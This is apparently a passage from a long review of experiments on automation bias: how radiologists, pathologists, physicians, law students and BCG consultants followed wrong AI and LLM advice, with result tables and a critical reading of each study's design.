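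| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then gave the right category less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists also followed the supposed AI more than the others did when it suggested a category that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

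These differences do not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because every reading came with a suggestion. Each difference combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the images correctly on their own, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have graded 40% correctly, the figures are reversed. The experiment is still strong evidence that the suggestions had a large influence in at least one direction, and probably in both.

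AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer. The radiologists also fixed their eyes on fewer of the relevant places and looked for less time. This fits the attentional account well. At least some of the omission errors seem to have come from not looking properly, rather than from looking carefully and then deferring to the AI.

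Neither experiment shows that AI makes mammography worse in practice. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), so the higher detection rate was not accompanied by more missed cancers. The trial compared whole screening procedures and did not count how often radiologists accepted wrong advice, which they may well have done sometimes. But Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, and a screening system that errs less often can do more good than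 harm even if radiologists find its errors hard to reject.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested a working AI system, which made its own errors, on 28 people who examined tissue samples professionally. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimates on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had ten seconds per image.

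The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that laboratories need for a common form of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above this threshold, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, a pathologist first placed the sample on the correct side of the threshold, then followed the AI's advice and moved it to the wrong side.

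This 7% can't be compared directly with the higher figures from mammography because the denominators differ. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start, where this kind of error could not occur. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong.

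There is also reason to think the AI did not cause all 38 errors. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal between pathologists, and the same pathologist might well give a different answer two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot separate this ordinary inconsistency from the AI's influence.

An aid can improve estimates on average and still worsen decisions that depend on a threshold. With AI, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But the AI moved their estimates to the wrong side of the 25% line in 38 cases and to the correct side in only 29.

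Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent; 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger under time pressure (28 percentage points compared with 19), but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of this. There is better evidence that pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. Their average reliance, measured on a variant of the weight-of-advice scale, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase.

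More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 on the same scale for each step up in experience (for example, from under five years to between five and ten). Participants who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more, and confidence was higher on average with the AI than without it. Consulting an aid may therefore be partly why a professional feels certain afterward. These figures do not separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice, so they do not show that experienced pathologists were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

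### When outcomes contradict the aid

In most of these experiments, people did not find out whether the aid had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether professionals correct their reliance once they see the results, using two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

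The AI's classification of patients as "highly sensitive" or not had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

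The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. Given how often they gave the drug to each group, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would have recovered. A rough tally of recoveries would therefore have seemed to confirm the AI's classification, although the gap existed only because physicians had withheld an effective drug from many patients in the second group. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

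The second experiment did not have that trap. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it more highly. They saw many patients recover after treatment and seem to have given too little weight to those who recovered without it.

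In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, it was sensible for the physicians to defer at first. They knew nothing about the disease, had no sign that the system was experimental and work in a profession that teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Their effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also do not show that the effect is specific to AI. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public with a classification that they did not describe as coming from an AI, so any authoritative label might have had this effect.

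### What may carry over to language models

The main reason to expect similar errors with LLMs is that checking a contract takes far more work than checking a gauge. But a lawyer has more at stake than a student taking part in an experiment for course credit, and can choose to check only the parts that matter most.

Omission errors probably occur with LLMs too. An LLM that lists four risks in a contract resembles an aid that announces some events and misses others, because in both cases the user can assume that anything not flagged is fine. The eye-tracking results suggest that people miss problems partly because of where they stop looking. But a mammogram has a limited area to search, whereas a legal argument may be missing from the document altogether, in which case searching the page more carefully would not reveal it.

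The implications of the finding on steady reliability are less clear for LLMs. An LLM's uneven accuracy might keep users alert, but people in the simulator did only one kind of monitoring, and the reliability changed every ten minutes. A consultant who uses an LLM for the same routine summaries every day may see steady performance for months and then give it a task it does badly.

The largest difference from LLMs is that most of the earlier aids gave a conclusion without an argument. A radiologist who saw a wrong BI-RADS category could check it only against the image. An LLM would also describe the supposed findings, and that description might persuade the radiologist or contain a detail that reveals the error. The pathology system came closest to this, since it marked the cells it had detected and showed example images to explain its estimates. But Rosbach and colleagues did not test it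 without the marks and examples, so their results do not show whether explanations helped.

Several authors expect LLMs to make the problem worse. *Black Box Warning* predicts that they will lead clinicians to make commission errors, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection. Sánchez thinks fluent generative models could plausibly cause a stronger bias, but says this is untested. The older experiments cannot show how strong it would be, because the researchers chose how often the aids failed, which was on 12% of events in the student simulator and 30% of the main set of mammograms. How often people accept an LLM's errors will depend on how often it makes them, how hard they are to spot and how much the user already knows.

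## Experiments with clinicians using language models

Most experiments with doctors and LLMs use vignettes, short written cases that take the place of real patients. The clearest evidence that an LLM can mislead doctors comes from a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025 and published in *NEJM AI*. Earlier trials had pointed to a different problem, that doctors with access to a strong model gained little from it.

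### Seeded errors in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each case, they could use their usual reference sources and choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

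*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry record from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The university's earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians named three diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

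| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval, from the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The researchers assigned physicians at random, so the errors are by far the most likely cause of a gap this large. They planned for 25 physicians in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, but ended up with 22.

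### What the 14-point gap contains

The 14-point gap understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation because it is averaged over six cases, three of which had no seeded errors for either group. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. By the same reasoning, the gap in correct top diagnoses would be about 37 points. Without the adjustment, physicians would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a faulty recommendation.

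The two groups may not have done equally well on the cases where the advice had no errors. A physician who spotted an error in one case may have become suspicious of good advice in the next, so part of the drop in scores may have come from cases without errors. Scores also varied much more in the group given advice with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, versus 19.7). That would happen if some physicians caught an error and scored well while others followed it and lost most of the points.

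According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If errors had no effect on physicians who never saw them, the 28-point gap on faulty cases would rise to about 40 points among those who did consult it (28 ÷ 0.7). This estimate is rough and depends on assumptions, but it suggests that a wrong recommendation had a large effect on the physicians who read it.

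It is harder to tell how much of that effect was damage because, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no group worked without AI advice. The 28-point gap on the faulty cases combines the benefit that physicians missed because the advice was wrong (g in the net-effect formula) with the damage that the wrong advice did (l), and the trial estimates only their sum. If 7 of the 28 points were damage, an aid like this would do more good than harm as long as it was right more than 25% of the time (7 ÷ 28). If 21 points were damage, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

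*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, included a group without an LLM. The 58 physicians who completed it had the same amount of training and the same 75 minutes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 85% in one trial and 71% in the other, so the cases probably differed in difficulty, and comparing the trials gives only weak evidence about whether wrong advice is worse than no LLM. If the cases were equally hard, physicians without an LLM would have scored about 43% on the faulty cases, compared with about 62% for physicians with access to wrong advice. The errors would then have deprived physicians of a benefit without leaving them worse off than if they had no LLM. This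 is possible because a recommendation with a wrong diagnosis can still list useful findings and tests.

Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level, although the AI may not have been an LLM. The Spanish voice-assistant simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues also included an unaided comparison, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether wrong advice did harm.

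The Pakistani trial also can't show whether the training helped, because all participants had to complete it before entering, which left no untrained group for comparison. It shows only that physicians can still have automation bias after 20 hours of instruction. The team's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, can't show whether training helps either, because all 72 participants had AI training.

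### Wrong advice from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in the trial resembles the effect of any wrong information, including a colleague's. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may be misled in the same way. The trial cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group that received the same errors from a different source.

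The closest test predates the spread of LLMs. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and diagnostic advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all of it, but some physicians saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not stop them from following it. 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases that came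 with wrong advice.

Other experiments have found some effect of the label. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. The AI label also led the Greek teachers to correct an unfairly low mark less. An AI label may add to the influence of advice in some settings, but most of the influence that Gaube and colleagues measured came from the advice itself.

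The objection is probably right that much of this effect is not peculiar to AI, but the effect may still be harmful. As Gaube and colleagues point out, physicians typically ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, whereas an automated aid can offer an answer before they start. An LLM is also available for every patient, and many doctors who use the same model may receive the same wrong advice.

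The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If people follow wrong advice from any source, changing their attitudes to AI will probably achieve little, and making advice easier to check should help more.

An experiment could settle how much the source of advice matters. Researchers would give clinicians correct or incorrect LLM-written advice, randomly labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. Including a group with no advice would let them separate the harm from incorrect advice from the missed benefit of correct advice, which the Pakistani trial could not do. The labels would not test whether the way LLMs write has its own effect, so another group should read advice written by a doctor, with the same errors in it.

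### When deferring makes sense

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that the right response to an AI's advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor, and on whether the two make the same errors. A simple rule is to follow whichever is more accurate. A doctor can improve on that rule only when the more accurate one is wrong and the other is right. There are few such cases if both tend to fail on the same patients.

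Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to work this out for one group of doctors. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer of an LLM-based assistant with its sources and could change their own. The published figures imply these counts:

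| Doctor's first answer | Assistant's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 608 |

The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with the assistant. The assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer. They lost more right answers through underreliance than through overreliance, with 61 lost by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice.

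The doctors' mistakes also overlapped with the assistant's. On their own, the doctors were wrong on 48% of the questions the assistant got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right. Both were wrong 44 times, compared with about 27 times if their errors had been unrelated. That left 48 decisions, or 6.5% of the total, in which a doctor's own answer could improve on the assistant's. Someone who always chose the right answer when either of them had it would have reached 94% accuracy.

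When the doctor and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right, the assistant was right in 78% of cases, so a doctor with no other information should have switched to its answer. The doctors switched in 64% of the cases where the assistant was right and only 35% of those where it was wrong, which shows that they had some other information about which answer was right.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors were selective about which advice they followed, and that automation bias would have meant almost never resisting wrong advice. That standard is too strict. The doctors abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the assistant's answer differed from theirs, but only 6 of 473 when it matched. The assistant probably caused nearly all of those 17 reversals.

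The case for deferring depends on the assistant staying this accurate. The questions came from public collections, which may have been in the model's training data. Chanda and colleagues also tested a version of the assistant built on a Llama 4 model, the same family they had used with the doctors, on open-ended questions from newer case reports. It got 62.2% right. These questions were of a different kind, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But a doctor who learned to trust the assistant on familiar problems could easily trust it too much on new ones.

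The Pakistani physicians' deference to the model also looks more reasonable given its relative accuracy. In the team's earlier trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians who used it, so following it was a sensible habit for a physician with no time to check. The researchers then made half of the recommendations wrong for one group, far more than such a physician had reason to expect. But they intended the errors to be ones a trained doctor could recognise, and deferring by habit works poorly when the doctor knows better.

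LUMS reports that physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases in the earlier trial. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. The physicians and the model therefore did not always make the same errors, and a careful physician could sometimes improve on the model's answer.

Rodman and Zwaan have since argued for evaluating the doctor and the model as a pair. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises their proposal, which includes testing whether the pair does better than human reasoning alone. The dermatologists and their assistant would pass that test comfortably but still do worse than the assistant alone, so researchers need to report that comparison too.

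### Doctors who gained little from a strong model

Early trials of GPT-4 had already found a gap between the model's own performance and that of doctors using it. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same cases without a physician.

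Many physicians in the GPT-4 group may not have seen the answers that scored 92%, so the trial does not establish that they rejected good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt through several versions, while the physicians wrote theirs as they went along, and nine of the 25 physicians in the group had used the tool once or never. The scoring also gave no points for a finding or next step that a physician left out, which may have favoured the model because it can fill in every box within seconds.

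Physicians in Pakistan gained far more from GPT-4o, improving by 27.5 points. Their training may be one reason, but they also used a later model, and their comparison group scored 43%, compared with 74% for the American one. That left so much more room for improvement that even untrained physicians might have gained a good deal.

A second American trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on management decisions, such as which test to order or which treatment to give, using five cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%; the adjusted difference was 6.5 points. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

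Part of the gain seems to have come from longer answers, because it shrank to 3.7 points when the researchers adjusted for length. More importantly for automation bias, physicians earned points for good decisions but lost none for bad ones, so a physician who copied a harmful suggestion along with several good ones would have scored well. The researchers assessed harm separately and found no clear difference. They judged the likelihood of harm to be high in 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and medium in 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it.

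Newer models outperform doctors by a much wider margin on cases like these. epocrates reports that a later model scored a median of 89% on management vignettes, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Both physician figures match the medians in the second American trial. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

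These comparisons probably overstate how well the models would perform in practice. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in their vignettes, and that a written case does not test whether someone can interview a patient. Still, the better the model, the more a patient loses when a doctor ignores it, so a remedy that only made doctors more suspicious of LLMs would be harder to justify now than in 2023.

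*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with an LLM outperformed, on average, clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with an LLM as either a first or a second opinion, though doctors working with the LLM did not necessarily do better than the LLM alone.

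### Junior and senior doctors

How well doctors know a subject should partly determine whether they catch an LLM's errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with 20 residents, all still training to be radiologists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

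ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 breast-imaging cases that described the findings in words, without images. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", and two radiologists checked all the material. The researchers made two versions of each case. In one, the risk estimate agreed with the radiologists' judgement. In the other, it fell in the wrong risk band and differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of every case, chose a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next.

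| Residents | Decision | Accuracy with a right estimate | Accuracy with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior | Management | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Junior | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Senior | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |

The wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents. Among junior residents, accuracy fell most on the malignant cases, where they chose the right management in 23 of 25 readings with a right estimate and in 12 of 25 with a wrong one. In a clinic, such a mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis. These gaps, too, combine the harm done by wrong estimates with the loss of the help that right ones give.

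The junior residents did trust the AI's estimate less when it was wrong, but their median confidence fell only from 4 out of 5 to 3, while the senior residents' fell from 5 to 1. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their management to follow the estimate. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm similarly acted against what they knew.

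The experiment was small, and it cannot show whether the senior residents were protected by their extra years of training or by their breast rotation, because they had both. Wrong estimates barely affected them, whereas in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists had poor accuracy when the suggestions were wrong. This may be because the advice was easier to check in the text cases. Someone had already found and described the abnormality, so a resident who knew the BI-RADS rules could compare the estimate with the description. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find the abnormality and judge it first. The wrong estimates in the text cases were also far off, which would have made them easier to notice.

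A larger study in dermatology also found that experience helps. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. The physicians were less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

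Career stage may partly explain the contrast with the Pakistani trial. That trial admitted provisionally registered doctors as well as fully registered ones, so some participants may have been near the start of their careers. All the participants had learned how LLMs go wrong, but this is different from knowing a disease well enough to spot a mistaken recommendation.

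## Experiments with lawyers, consultants and analysts

Experiments with lawyers and consultants have mostly measured the quality and speed of their work, so they provide little evidence about whether participants accept wrong answers. Few trials have planted errors in an LLM's advice to practising lawyers, as Qazi and colleagues did with physicians. The two main legal trials tested law students and did not plant errors. The best evidence of overreliance comes from management consultants, who worked on a business case that researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to weigh financial data against interview notes, so the case also resembles the work of a business analyst. None of these experiments included intelligence analysts.

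### Invented material in students' legal work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer kinds of tool. Vincent AI is a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation: it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. OpenAI's o1-preview is a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Upper-level students from two American law schools completed six assignments, some with Vincent AI, some with o1-preview and some without AI. The assignments included writing a persuasive letter, analysing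 a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports most of the preprint's figures. vLex, which then owned Vincent AI, gives the count of invented material for students without AI in its announcement *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality (four of six assignments) | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | comparison group |
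| Time saved (five of six assignments) | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | comparison group |
| Gain in productivity | 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% | comparison group |
| Pieces of invented material | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The published version gives productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Time savings alone could not produce gains this large, since cutting the time by 37% increases output per hour by only about 59%. The measure presumably also reflects better work. According to LawNext, 127 students took part, while *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent AI, gives 137 for the published trial. Two law firms and the two law schools funded the research, and OpenAI and vLex gave participants free access to their tools.

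Most of the improvement in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. LawNext describes only one exception, which is that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed a single document supplied with the assignment. The tools therefore improved the writing more reliably than the accuracy, which could make any remaining errors harder for a supervisor to notice.

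The counts of invented material are too small to support strong conclusions. If students were equally likely to hand in invented material with o1-preview and with Vincent AI, chance alone would split 14 instances at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. The equivalent figure for o1-preview against no AI, an 11 to 4 split, is about 12%. Both calculations assume that the instances were independent and that students completed equal numbers of assignments in each way. A real difference between the tools is still plausible, because retrieval gives a tool real sources to cite. Harvard JOLT's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* notes that o1-preview occasionally invented whole legal cases. But vLex's claim that Vincent AI produced fewer inventions than unaided students is based on three instances against four.

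The trial also provides little evidence of how carefully the students checked, because the researchers counted only the inventions that remained in the finished work. The 11 that remained in work done with o1-preview could be what was left after the students removed 39 of 50, which would suggest fairly good checking, or one of 12, which would suggest hardly any. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the model's original answers with what the students submitted.

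Invented cases have embarrassed lawyers in court, but they are among the easiest errors to check, since a lawyer can search for the case by name. A count of invented material would miss an error like the one about clause 14, a real clause that the LLM misread. Clio argues that retrieval shifts the risk from invented authorities to real ones that the tool misdescribes or misapplies. If so, the students using Vincent AI may have accepted errors about real authorities that its low count of invented material would not include.

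### Using AI from the outset or only at the end

To judge an LLM's legal analysis, a lawyer has to understand the law. Some researchers fear that people who let an LLM read the sources will understand them less well and so become less able to catch its later mistakes. Four professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested the first part of this idea in autumn 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four linked tasks, all on restrictions that bind later owners of personal property:

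1. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo that combined five legal sources into a single account of the rule.
2. They had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem, and could consult their first memo.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo.

Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task. Nobody used AI for the second and third tasks, and everybody used Gemini for the fourth. The trial compared students who used AI for the first and last tasks with students who used it only for the last.

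Students who used Gemini finished their first memos sooner than the other group, and their memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better second memos after losing access to Gemini, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse. Their earlier use of AI did not reduce their comprehension of the law.

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the result to Gemini having helped students understand the rule. The advantage in the third task disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo, which fits this explanation. It also fits the simpler explanation that students who had used Gemini had better notes, since they could consult their first memo during the third task. They could have written better second memos without understanding the law any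 better. The multiple-choice questions test understanding more directly because students answered them without the sources or AI. The answers are some evidence that using Gemini did no harm, but six questions cannot measure comprehension very precisely.

Schwarcz says that the researchers also told the AI group to upload the sources, ask Gemini for a summary, read the sources themselves, check the summary against them and ask about anything unclear. A busy associate might skip the reading. The trial had no group that used Gemini without these instructions, so it cannot show whether they made a difference. The high marks don't prove that students followed them either, because if Gemini's summary was mostly right, a student who copied it unread would also have done well.

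Students may have relied too much on Gemini in the revision task. Those with weaker second memos tended to improve them with it, while some of those with stronger memos made theirs worse. Schwarcz suspects that students were tired after a long experiment, had little time and accepted changes that made their writing less precise, though he stresses that this is speculation. Writers can easily miss a small change in wording that alters a sentence's meaning, because they already know what the sentence was supposed to mean.

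Part of this pattern could have occurred without AI. Marks for legal writing depend partly on luck, and the memos with the highest marks will include more than their share of lucky ones. If graders marked the same memos again, the top group's average would tend to fall and the bottom group's would tend to rise. Every student revised with Gemini, so there was no comparison group that spent the same 20 minutes revising by hand. Such a group would have shown how much of the change came from luck in the marking.

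The two trials suggest that an LLM can help students produce better legal work, and that using one at the start of a task doesn't necessarily weaken their understanding of the law. Both results concern the gain from mostly good advice (g in the net-effect formula). The trials didn't measure the loss from wrong advice (l), because they didn't control whether the advice was right.

### The missing trial with practising lawyers

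Law students are cheaper to recruit than lawyers. Schwarcz estimates that a trial would need roughly 100 practising lawyers for three hours each, and says he has not been able to pay for it. He considers his students good stand-ins for lawyers in their first or second year of practice. He expects senior lawyers to use AI better, since much of their job is judging other people's drafts and noticing what is missing.

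That prediction is reasonable but untested, and experience did not reliably protect radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. Senior lawyers may also be working outside their field, or have less time to read the sources than the junior lawyers who report to them.

Lawyers probably can't rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) measured how often LLMs gave a wrong verdict on Indian law with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10, and found a pronounced pattern of such errors across the systems tested. A lawyer who checked only the answers the model expressed low confidence in would miss these errors.

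A trial to fill this gap could use a contract like the solicitor's supply agreement. Researchers would randomly assign lawyers to review it without AI, with an accurate LLM review, or with an LLM review that misread one clause and omitted another. They would then count how many lawyers repeated the misreading, how many noticed the omitted clause and how many deleted correct points. The group without AI would show how often lawyers make the same mistakes unaided.

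### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

An experiment with consultants comes close to this design. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to test 758 of its consultants, about 7% of those who did not manage others (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). The participants were early in their careers. They had a reason to try hard, because the firm took the experiment into account in their annual bonuses and told managers who had finished in the top 20%.

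The researchers gave 385 of the consultants tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market and writing a press release for it. The other 373 had to advise the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands, for men, women and children, to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but the interviews included details that changed the answer. The researchers adjusted the case until GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone only pasted in the materials and the question.

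Within each set of tasks, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training. The results for the clothing company were as follows:

| Group | Consultants | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the advice (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
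| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The experiment included a group that worked without AI, so it shows that access to GPT-4 made consultants less accurate. Consultants with GPT-4 and no training gave the right recommendation 14 percentage points less often than those without AI. About 29% of the consultants with GPT-4 and no training were wrong, compared with about 16% of those without AI, so roughly half of the errors in the GPT-4 group would probably have happened anyway.

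The effect may have been larger than 14 points among consultants who read a wrong recommendation, because others may have worked out the answer before asking GPT-4 or written prompts that led it to the right brand. Most consultants with GPT-4 still reached the right answer.

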